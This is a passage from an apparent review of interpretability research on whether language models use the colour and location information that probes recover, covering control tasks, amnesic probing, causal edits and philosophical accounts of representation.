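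Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that some probes use unrelated features even without noise. Their proof covers probes that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Such a probe will use an unrelated feature if that feature also separates the examples nearest the boundary, even when the right feature alone would give perfect accuracy. In their example, a classifier predicts people's profession without using gender, but starts to depend on gender after the researcher removes the "gender" direction. They found similar damage in experiments on real and synthetic text. The risk is considerable for colour and location, because latitude correlates with climate, language and wealth, and common colour words differ from rare ones in much more than colour.

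### What better probes repair

Much of the debate about probes has instead been about whether a good score reflects the hidden states or the probe's own learning. Control tasks address this and can change a study's conclusions. Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of an older language model, ELMo. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 per cent against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

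Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction that control tasks depend on. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about a property $T$, such as a word's part of speech, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state $R$ is known. A probe's average error can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view there is no difference between a probe that finds the information in the hidden state and one that learns the task.

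Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by the same reasoning, a model's hidden states can't contain more information about a property than the sentence does, because the model computes them from the sentence. For example, anyone with a table of colour words and their CIELAB coordinates can look up the position of "red", so by this measure a hidden state for "red" can't be more informative about the colour than the word itself.

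Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the plain version, but the plain version is far more useful to a reader without the key. They therefore count only information that a specified family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. They also give credit only for what a simpler baseline lacks. If $B$ is a fixed word vector and $h$ the hidden state, they train one probe on both together and another on $B$ with zeros in place of $h$, and take the difference:

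$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

Ordinary comparisons had suggested that information about parts of speech fades in RoBERTa's later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while the information that comes from context lasts much longer. Conditional probing is also the right kind of comparison for maps, because Barenholtz's probes recovered much of the world map from fixed word vectors.

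*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the length of the message needed to transmit the labels and the probe together, so a probe's complexity counts against it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe. It reports a probe that scored 74 per cent on random labels, although other tests suggested that the probe was learning little itself.

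The most useful control tasks probably target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis still beat that control. A similar control for a map would shuffle coordinates only among places in the same country. A probe that detected only the country would do about as well on the shuffled map as on the real one.

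Hue in the toy model passes all these tests. A simple probe recovers it, fails when the labels are shuffled, and adds information that a vector for frequency alone lacks. But the tests only compare one external probe with another. They don't use the model's own weights on hue, which are zero.

### Experiments that separate decoding from use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode properties that don't help with their training task. The networks' task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They were trained on 69,652 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kinds of network on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. They then froze the networks and trained probes to tell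 past from present tense, using different verbs in the probes' training and test sentences.

The probes did equally well whether the networks were trained on mixed tenses or on the past tense alone. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.9 per cent with mixed tenses and 82.8 per cent with the past tense alone, where guessing would give 50. Results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, but it was still almost the same whether or not the training pairs varied in tense.

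In a simpler test, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to detect whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, where it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect which strings contained "c", although less accurately in smaller networks. Information about the input can apparently remain in a hidden state just because nothing in training removes it.

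These networks were small and had narrow tasks. A language model has the much broader task of predicting all kinds of text, and knowing that Oslo is in the north must sometimes help with that. So the experiments don't make it likely that a language model ignores location, but they do mean that a probe could score highly even if the model ignored it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested use more directly in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed a property from BERT and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. To remove the property, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for the last layer, in a set-up where BERT's input includes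 the word it has to predict and its accuracy before any removal is about 94 per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always naming the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
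| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Parts of speech and phrase boundaries are both easy to decode from BERT's representations, but removing them has very different effects. Without the 12 basic parts of speech, BERT misses about a third of the words it used to get right. Without phrase boundaries, it does slightly better. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal, though six is too few to establish much.

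Elazar and colleagues are cautious about what removing information proves. When they removed information about phrase boundaries from middle layers while hiding the word to be predicted, accuracy did fall, so BERT may use that information earlier and merely carry it to the end. Their method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes restored a property that the method had removed. To check whether they had removed too much, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. Accuracy returned to 97 per cent for the 12 parts of speech. It reached only 74 per cent for grammatical relations, where they had removed 738 directions, which suggests that they had removed other information too.

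Kumar and colleagues criticise amnesic probing because a drop in accuracy need not come from removing the property that the researcher meant to remove, as the two-number example illustrates. The absence of a drop can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to cases in which a model's behaviour survives an ablation because another pathway takes over. Removing a direction therefore gives better evidence than a probe score, but neither a drop nor the absence of one is decisive.

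Later work with more precise edits has also found that a model may not use information that probes can recover. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer models to close nested brackets, which requires finding the most recent opening bracket that is still open. Probes could also recover how deeply nested a position was and how far apart two brackets were in the nested structure. On the harder versions of the task, ablating the depth direction had no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to the opening bracket it matches lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, whereas blocking a random connection lowered it by about one point.

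Sharma and colleagues edited the numbers that the attention step compares in these models, and found that the depth and distance directions do help determine where attention goes. So whether a representation counts as unused can depend on where the researcher makes the edit, even in a model with two layers and a known solution.

In large language models, the directions that a good probe relies on most may not be the ones that most affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that distinguishes true from false statements, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ablating features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6 per cent of cases, nearly three times as often as ablating the features that best matched the probe's weights. *Linear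 Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could often recover the broader category that a word belongs to in Qwen3 14B, but edits along the directions they found gave little control over the model's words. The same kind of edit worked much better in two Llama models. A colour or map direction that affects one model's behaviour could therefore have no effect on another's.

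### Strong signals and important ones

Representational similarity analysis trains no probe, so there is no probe that could learn the answer itself, but it has a related weakness. It gives most weight to whatever varies most in the hidden states, which may not be what the model relies on most. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two yes-or-no features of its input, one simple and one complicated. The network computed both perfectly, and its last step used both in the same way. Yet just before that step, the simple feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in the network's activity and the complicated one for about 5 per cent.

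As a result, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained on the simple feature alone, and very different from one trained on the complicated feature alone. Even networks trained only on the complicated feature didn't look very similar to one another. Lampinen and colleagues say this is partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and partly because a complicated feature can be represented in several ways.

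Colour could still play a large part in the model's computation despite its low rank correlation of 0.24 with CIELAB, because a small part of the hidden state can have an important effect. Similarly, a clear colour wheel in a plot of the three directions with the most variation could come from a feature that is strong for reasons unrelated to its role in the computation. Lampinen and colleagues add that their networks did use the strong, simple features, so a strong signal is a reasonable place to start looking.

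A system can use information that no ordinary probe would find. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, is an extreme case that proves this. Each intermediate result looks meaningless without the key, but the calculation depends on it completely. A language model is unlikely to learn anything like this because such schemes are too slow.

### The same problem in brain research

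Neuroscientists have argued about decoding for much longer. An experimenter with a brain scanner and a trained classifier can often work out what a person is looking at from the activity of one brain area. That doesn't show that the rest of the brain extracts the same information from that area. The classifier combines measurements from many points and has learned from correctly labelled examples, and other brain areas may have neither advantage. The same question arises for colour, which can be decoded from the early visual area V1.

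Lampinen and colleagues cite critics who consider it logically invalid to infer how the brain works from successful decoding. They also describe researchers who still think decoding is worth doing, and who count a pattern of activity as a representation if the expected content can be reliably decoded from it and changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. For example, reactivating the pattern for a stimulus should produce the response to that stimulus even when the stimulus is absent. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a similar standard themselves. Adopting it means accepting the critics' main point, because decoding becomes only half of the evidence. The other half is much easier to obtain in a language model than in a brain, because a researcher can set any number in a hidden state to any value and rerun the same sentence.

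Brain research also shows the risk of false positives. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a version of BERT with random weights. Although this model had learned nothing, a probe on its hidden states could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive. Random weights scramble the information about a review's words without erasing it, so a probe can still learn from it.

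The study's proposed remedy is to run every analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well. For colour and maps, this would separate what training put into the hidden states from what the input words and the probe supply on their own. It wouldn't show whether the model uses the information, because training can also produce information that the model carries without using.

### What a probe is good for

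A failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. If no method could recover latitude from a layer's hidden states, later layers could not get it from them either. Ravichander and colleagues make a similar point about negative results. In practice, though, researchers try only a few kinds of probe, and a failure rules out only the forms of information that those probes can detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the hidden states for the parts of the image that contained objects affected the answer, although linear probes could barely recover the count from them. In the last layer, probes recovered the count well from the same positions, but editing the hidden states there had no effect on the answer.

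A successful readout is more informative when the probe has to generalise to cases unlike those it was trained on, because the probe then has less opportunity to supply the answer itself. Gurnee and Tegmark's tests with whole countries or types of place left out of the training data were therefore more informative than their overall scores. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues see probes as most useful for finding surprisingly simple relationships between hidden states and complex properties. For example, a weighted sum of a language model's hidden states roughly gives latitude, although nobody designed the model to work that way. This needs an explanation, whether or not that explanation involves the model using the information.

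Probes can help researchers choose what to edit, and sometimes they find information the model uses. Belinkov describes a study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to predict whether a verb's subject was singular or plural. When they used the probe to adjust a language model's hidden states as it ran, the model became better at sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement, so the probe had found something the model used. Belinkov also cites a study in which models tended to rely more on properties that were easier to extract, so being able to decode a property can be a useful clue that the model uses it.

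Lampinen and colleagues point out that this way of choosing edits is also biased, because researchers usually edit the features that their probes and plots have already found, which tend to be the strong and simple ones. If editing a latitude direction changes the model's answers, that direction matters, but the model may also represent location in ways that nobody has tested.

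## What would make a representation meaningful to the model

Editing hidden states can show that a language model depends on a latitude direction without showing that the model uses it as latitude. Philosophers have argued for decades, mostly about brains, over what makes an internal state stand for one thing rather than another. Since 2023, several have turned those arguments into tests for language models. They agree that carrying information about something isn't enough for a state to stand for it, but disagree about what else is needed.

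Some of the disagreement is about what "representation" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term, and separates four properties that people often treat as one. An internal state may carry information about something, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that the rest of the system could use, and the system may actually use it. The signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify an object, which is useful, but the brain has to process them much further before it can use them for this. A rat in a maze might have easily readable information about the texture of the walls that doesn't help it find the cheese.

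Machine learning researchers often call any state that carries information a representation. By that standard, the ring of colour words clearly represents colour. Baker and colleagues think this loose sense suits some kinds of research, but they point out that it doesn't allow for a representation being wrong. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for an object on the right. The flipped image contains as much information as the normal one, so a definition based only on information can't explain why the person's visual system has got the location wrong.

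A researcher could give a language model the equivalent of those glasses. Suppose $v$ is a direction that runs from green to red, and $h$ is a hidden state measured from the average of all the hidden states. The edit

$$\tilde h = h - 2\,\frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

reverses the state along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. A linear probe refitted to the reversed states would score exactly as it did before, because it only has to reverse its own weights along $v$. The later layers keep their old weights. If they use $v$ as redness, the model should start treating tomatoes as green.

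### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains in detail how such edits bear on representation. Under Harding's three criteria, hidden states represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform a task, and a hidden state could misrepresent the property. A task is a set of inputs with a score for how good each output is. Harding treats everything after the layer under study as the downstream reader, which turns the hidden state into an output.

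For information, Harding asks only for a probe with a low enough error on new inputs. Use is harder to test, because nobody knows how the downstream reader extracts the property, if it does so at all. Harding's solution is to treat probes as stand-ins for the reader. The researcher collects successful probes that the reader could plausibly resemble, which usually means linear ones that are no larger than necessary. An edit $a$ counts as removing information only if it makes every one of these probes less certain:

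$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big) \quad \text{for every such probe } g,$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the probe's prediction. If a probe gives a lime a 90 per cent chance of being green and a 10 per cent chance of being yellow, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the edit makes it 50–50, the entropy rises to 1 bit. The edit must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties nearly unchanged, such as whether a lime is a fruit or "lime" a common word. In the toy model with two numbers, removing the supposed hue direction also changed frequency, so that edit would have failed this requirement.

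The output then has to get worse in a way that fits the property. Harding gives a referee's example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent probability and "are" at 1 per cent. If blurring the information about singular and plural moves both verbs to 50 per cent, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead switches to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", its output may be worse, but it still favours a singular verb. Similarly, a model that has lost information about hue should give "green" and "yellow" similar probabilities when describing a lime. If it no longer predicts that limes are sour, the edit has probably damaged something else.

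A researcher can test for misrepresentation by trying to correct a mistake the model makes. Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone suggests this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher would change the hidden state until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leave other properties unchanged, and check whether BERT becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

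The same test works for places. Suppose a model answers that Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles. Reno is actually about a degree and a half further west. If the probes place Reno too far east, and moving its hidden state to the correct longitude fixes the answer, then the original state misrepresented where Reno is. If the probes already place Reno correctly, the mistake arises somewhere else, perhaps because the model answers from the fact that Nevada is east of California and never compares the two cities' longitudes.

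The possibility of error matters because a plain correlation can't be wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. A hidden state could therefore never carry the information that Reno is east of Los Angeles, because Reno is west of it. The model can be mistaken about Reno only if it treats the state as giving Reno's position even when that position is wrong.

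Harding doesn't present the three criteria as a complete definition and accepts that real experiments can only approximate the tests. Nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property that an edit might disturb. Researchers can partly address this by comparing an edit's side effects with those of random edits of the same size.

### Accurate maps and lost drivers

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees about information and use but has two objections to the rest. The first is that Harding focuses on a single task. If the tests succeed, they show that a state represents colour for that task, such as naming the colours of fruit. Yetman compares a representation to a map of Toronto, which explains how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Similarly, if a model represents colour, that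 should help explain everything it does with colour. This objection matters here because some tasks demand much less than others. For example, a model can name the colours of fruit without representing which colours are close together.

Yetman also objects to the misrepresentation criterion. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) influenced most of this work, holds that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. Yetman replies that an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. For example, a driver who always lines up an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map on which only the highways are right.

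These examples are a reason not to make error part of the definition, but they are a much weaker objection to using error as a test. Editing a hidden state leaves the rest of the model the same, which is like changing the map without changing how the driver reads it. The highway driver will get lost when asked to take a side street, so researchers need to ask the model questions that depend on the part of the representation they have made wrong. They can learn very little from a correct answer to any other question.

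In place of Harding's criteria, Yetman proposes four conditions that are enough for representation when they hold together, though perhaps not all necessary. An internal state represents a feature if

- it carries information about the feature,
- the system can exploit that information,
- exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and
- the state is part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour.

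Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman doesn't accept robust behaviour alone as proof. Suppose a driver called Maha has never driven from work to her children's school before, but manages to collect them. She may have a map in her head, or she may have tried every road in turn or followed a habit of turning right that happens to work in that neighbourhood. To find out, we have to look at the mechanism. For a language model, Yetman recommends editing the internal state and checking that the right kind of behaviour changes. If removing information about parts of speech from the state only makes the model confuse dogs with horses, then the state has no role in how the model handles parts of speech.

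Yetman treats success with a carefully chosen probe as enough to show that the model can exploit the information. This standard is generous, and even the toy model that gave hue a weight of zero would meet it, since hue was present in the simplest possible form. Telling a used state from an unused one therefore depends almost entirely on the condition about the mechanism.

### A likeness that the model exploits

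Hidden states could pass all of these tests while the model treated colours purely as labels. That would be a strange way to represent colour, because a colour's place in CIELAB consists of nothing but its distances and directions from other colours. Structural accounts of representation start from relations of this kind. They hold that a set of internal states represents a set of things partly because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things, as on a map. If $f$ assigns a hidden state to each colour, the likeness requires, at least roughly, that

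$$d(a,b) < d(a,c) \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(a)-f(b)\| < \|f(a)-f(c)\|,$$

where $d$ is the distance in CIELAB. The rank correlations of Abdou and colleagues measure how often something like this holds.

However, a likeness is very easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines a frog in whose brain the distances between patterns of activity happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog doesn't represent the asteroids. In an example from Shea, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to match some set of relations in a person's surroundings. Nothing in the brain responds to the shade of a neuron, so the match has no effect on what the brain does.

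Following Shea, Williams counts a likeness as representation only if the system exploits it. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the internal states, and the system must do its task better the closer the likeness is. The standard example is a rat's place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to excite one another strongly. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can run through these connections in advance to find the shortest way to a goal. If that is right, a network whose connections matched the layout less well would give the rat worse routes. (Researchers have traced the use of a map inside an artificial navigation model too.)

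Being sensitive to each state separately is not the same as being sensitive to the relations among them. Suppose a layer represents three colours by a single number, with red at 0, orange at 1 and yellow at 2. One downstream reader, the namer, has a list: it writes "red" below 0.5, "orange" from 0.5 to 1.5 and "yellow" above that. Another, the comparer, works out how far orange is from each of the other two and answers with the nearer one. Both start from the same hidden states, so probes and tables of distances give the same results for both. An edit that moves orange separates them:

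| Position of orange | What the namer writes | Distance to red | Distance to yellow | What the comparer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | orange | 1.0 | 1.0 | a tie |
| 1.2 | orange | 1.2 | 0.8 | yellow, by 0.4 |
| 1.4 | orange | 1.4 | 0.6 | yellow, by 0.8 |
| 1.6 | yellow | 1.6 | 0.4 | yellow, by 1.2 |

The namer would work just as well if the colours were in any other order along the line, as long as its list changed to match, so it doesn't use the fact that orange lies between red and yellow. Yet it would pass Harding's tests if they were applied to colour names, because blurring the number would make its choice of name less certain and restoring the number would correct it. Only the comparer uses the metric structure. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to apply Harding's tests to relations, such as being closer to yellow than to red, and check whether the answers shift by the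 right amounts.

Some evidence suggests that language models are sensitive to relations between hidden states. Williams describes an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick asked models for the capitals of countries. In certain layers, the models turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a vector to the hidden state. When the researchers added that vector to the state for another country, it tended to produce the right capital, such as Beijing for China and Mogadishu for Somalia, although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The later layers apparently respond to an offset from one state to another. But an offset between a country and its capital isn't a distance between two colours, and Williams leaves open whether models respond to distances in general.

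### Colour or the statistics of colour words

A model may use the distances among its hidden states without using them as distances between colours. Word statistics share some of the layout of colour space and of the map, so the distances might help the model because they resemble those statistics. Williams regards this as the main rival explanation of Abdou and colleagues' result.

Williams proposes testing which likeness the model exploits by editing its hidden states. For colour, this would mean adjusting the states at some layer so that their distances fit CIELAB more closely, and separately adjusting them to fit the word statistics more closely. If one adjustment improves the model's performance more than the other, that is evidence that the model exploits the likeness which that adjustment strengthened. The test can only work where the two geometries disagree. Williams gives the example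 of Australia, which is probably mentioned more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Similarly, black and white are at opposite ends of CIELAB's lightness axis, but the two words constantly appear together. So do "London" and "New York", although the cities are 5,600 km apart. Chen and colleagues edited location states towards and away from the true map in 2023, but Williams points out that they did not compare the true map with a map of word statistics.

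The result also depends on what counts as good performance. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and the news had not yet spread. A model that answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about which word people are most likely to write next. Williams argues that the proper standard depends on the model's training. Next-word training rewards probable text, so a model with only that training succeeds by giving probable answers. Many chatbots are later trained using people's ratings of their answers for qualities such as honesty, and for those models success includes being right about the world.

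This matters in practice for colour. The most likely word before "wine" may be "white", although the wine is pale yellow. An edit that made a model represent the wine's colour more accurately could easily make it worse at predicting the word. A researcher who scored only word prediction might then conclude that the model doesn't use colour, when the model had used the more accurate colour and so become less likely to predict the conventional "white". Harding avoids the issue by stipulating the task, which is reasonable for explaining how a model does that task. Williams wants to know whether the hidden states are about the world at all, and for that purpose the researcher can't simply choose the task.

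### A measure in bits

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, tried to capture representation in a single number. They were studying simulated agents that have sensors and act on what they detect. Their measure, $R$, is the information that an agent's internal states $M$ carry about its environment $E$, beyond what its sensors $S$ already show:

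$$R = I(E;M \mid S) = H(E \mid S) - H(E \mid S, M).$$

$H(E \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the environment for someone who sees only the agent's sensors, and $H(E \mid S, M)$ is the uncertainty that remains after they also see its internal states. For a digital camera, $R$ is zero because its internal states depend entirely on what comes through the lens.

Marstaller and colleagues evolved agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and the agent's four sensors had a gap in the middle, so an agent usually couldn't tell a block's size from a single sensor reading, let alone its direction, and had to remember earlier readings. The researchers evolved 200 populations for 10,000 generations with each of two kinds of controller, a small neural network and a network of logic gates. They could also measure $R$ for one feature at a time, such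 as the block's size or whether it was to the agent's left.

On average, $R$ rose as the agents got better at the task. At the end of the runs, logic-gate agents with a higher $R$ tended to perform better (a correlation of 0.55), but there was no significant correlation among the neural networks (−0.10). Eighteen of the 200 logic-gate runs reached a perfect score, while the best neural network got 77 of its 80 decisions right. Marstaller and colleagues suspect that neural networks of this type form memories less easily. But a network could evidently do quite well at the task without a high $R$.

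The measure is awkward to apply to a language model because the model's only input is text, which fully determines its hidden states. If $S$ is the whole text, the hidden states can't reduce any uncertainty that the text leaves, so $R$ is zero whatever the model represents. Taking $S$ to be only the current token is more useful. Suppose a story says that a ball is red or blue, with equal probability, and the next sentence begins with "It". The token "It" contains no information about the colour, so if the hidden state at that token identifies the colour, $R$ is 1 bit.

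$R$ therefore measures what the model remembers from earlier in the text. Knowing that limes are green does not raise $R$, because the token "lime" already determines the fruit's typical colour. The formula also leaves out the model's output, so a hidden state could have a high $R$ even if the model never used it. Marstaller and colleagues linked $R$ to use only by comparing it with performance across many evolved agents. For a single language model, editing the hidden state is a more direct way to test whether the model uses it.

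### Training as selection

These measures and edits don't take into account where a state came from, but some philosophers think a state's origin determines what it is about. Their worry goes back to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). A very intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable and listens to two people exchanging messages. It learns the patterns so well that it can cut the cable and reply in place of one of them. But it has never seen a coconut, and nothing seems to connect its signals for "coconut" to coconuts. A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position with the colour red and the city of Oslo.

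Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a language model has a stronger claim to meaningful representations than it appears to. In their view, an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. They take the idea of function from biology. Hearts make noise as well as pump blood, but pumping is their function because it is why animals with hearts survived. A state can fail to perform its function, which is how a representation can be wrong.

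Carrying information about the world is an easy requirement for a language model's representations to meet. People wrote the text the model was trained on, and the colours and places around them influenced what they wrote, so the world indirectly affects the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with what most people know about enriched uranium. Most people have never been near any, but their statements are still about uranium because they got their beliefs from others who had some connection to it.

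They explain function by treating training as a process of selection. The clearest case is the later stage in which people compare answers. Suppose judges rank pairs of answers only by truthfulness, and training then makes the more truthful answer in each pair more likely. Some internal states persist through this process because they track facts and so help produce true answers. Tracking those facts becomes their function, and the model can have such states even if it still makes mistakes.

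Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more cautious case for next-word training alone. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so keeping track of the situation can be an efficient way to predict the words. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues found directions in its hidden states for whether each square held the current player's piece or the opponent's. When they flipped a square inside the model, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that ordinary text lacks the strict rules of a game, so they expect similar results only in limited domains. They mention colour as a possible one, since success at matching colour words to numerical colour codes depends on the colours themselves.

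Williams is more sceptical about next-word training, because it does nothing to discourage a false continuation when that continuation is the most probable one. Williams allows that a model might track the real world as a means of predicting text, so the disagreement is only about what such training selects for. Another critic, Jumbly Grindrod, finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training should determine whether a model has meaning, when models are already impressive without that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaningful internal states are separate matters, and that many simple organisms have meaningful internal states without impressive output.

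This argument probably supports colour labels better than colour distances. Judges will mark down an answer that calls limes blue, which favours states that track which things are green. But they will rarely see an answer whose truth depends on whether orange is closer to red or to pink, and by how much. The argument is stronger for distances between cities, since people ask how far apart places are and can check the answer. A model could still learn the commonly stated distances one by one without having a map.

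Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose weights are, by coincidence, identical to those of a fully trained one. They accept that its states would not be about anything, because nothing selected them. Yet the two models would respond identically to every question and every edit. If history matters in this way, an experiment on a finished model can show what a state does but not why it is there.

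### Action with something at stake

Other researchers object that neither kind of training provides the right sort of history. In *Generating meaning* (2024), Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston argue that meaning depends on acting in the world to stay alive. Their theory, active inference, starts from the fact that a living thing has to keep itself within a narrow range of conditions, such as a body temperature of about 37 °C for a human. *Active inference goes to school* explains that, in this theory, the brain has a model of what causes its sensations and uses it to choose actions that keep the body within that range. When its predictions fail, the brain revises the model or acts to change what it senses.

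An animal's model of the world must include the effects of its own actions, and the animal tests that model every time it moves. Pezzulo and colleagues call current generative AI passive because it learns from data without intervening in the world the data describe. They consider such intervention essential to genuine understanding.

The view is appealing when applied to distance. For a thirsty animal, the distance to a river determines how much effort the walk will take and whether the animal will get there. The animal suffers if its estimate is wrong, and it can correct the estimate by walking. A text-only model that puts Oslo too close to Rome faces no consequences while it is running, and it can't check the distance by travelling. Its state for the distance might guide its answers very precisely without the distance making any difference to the model.

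Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for an internal state to be about the world, though they don't discuss *Generating meaning*. A robot system called SayCan uses a language model to break instructions into steps the robot can carry out, but its designers didn't train the model further on whether the robot succeeded. The model's internal states are therefore the same as before it was attached to a robot, and no more about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a body isn't necessary because training on truthfulness can select the right states through text alone.

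SayCan is a poor counterexample to active inference, however, because that theory requires a system that learns from the results of its actions, not just one with motors. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that when engineers do train a model on robot control, as with RT-2, success in handling objects plausibly selects for states that track those objects. The two sides still disagree about whether a model's representations can be meaningful without such training.

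The uranium example also supports an objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière. People who have never seen uranium have handled other metals and felt how heavy they are, so what they hear about uranium builds on their own experience. A text-only model has never had such experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that a state can represent something even if the system it belongs to understands nothing. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges, and nobody supposes that those cells understand edges. The two explicitly make no claim that language models understand what they write.

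Both sides could be right, since Coelho Mollo and Millière are asking what a state stands for and Pezzulo and colleagues are asking what it takes to understand. A hidden state might stand for the distance from Oslo to Rome, in the sense that later layers use it as that distance and make errors when it is wrong, even if nothing that matters to the model depends on the distance. Researchers can test whether later layers use the state this way in a text-only model. To test Pezzulo and colleagues' stronger requirement, they would have to give a model control of something like a robot with a limited battery and edit its estimate of the distance to the charger. They could see whether it turned back too late, and whether it took new measurements and corrected the estimate. The experiment couldn't show whether running out of power would matter to the robot in the way that thirst matters to an animal.

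### The conditions in order

Leaving aside whether anything is at stake for the model, the conditions for a colour or distance state run roughly from weaker to stronger:

1. The property is decodable. Researchers can test this with probes and control tasks, without changing anything in the model.
2. The format is one that the later layers could use. Success with small linear probes is evidence of this, but only indirect evidence, because the probes are stand-ins for the downstream reader.
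3. The model uses the state. Removing hue or location makes the output worse, while probes for other properties give nearly the same results as before. Edits can test this, although nobody can check every other property.
4. The model uses the state as colour or location. Blurring it leads to confusion between similar colours or nearby places, a wrong value leads to the matching mistakes across several tasks, and restoring the right value removes them. Edits can test this too.
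5. The model exploits the distances. Moving orange towards red changes the model's judgements of similarity by about the right amount, and distorting the layout makes it less accurate. Fitting the states more closely to CIELAB or the real map also helps more than fitting them to word statistics. Edits can test this wherever the two layouts disagree.
6. Training selected the state because it tracks colour or distance. Editing a finished model can't show this. Researchers would have to compare models from separate training runs, in which the true colours or distances either did or did not affect the feedback.

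## What the model's own answers and self-reports show

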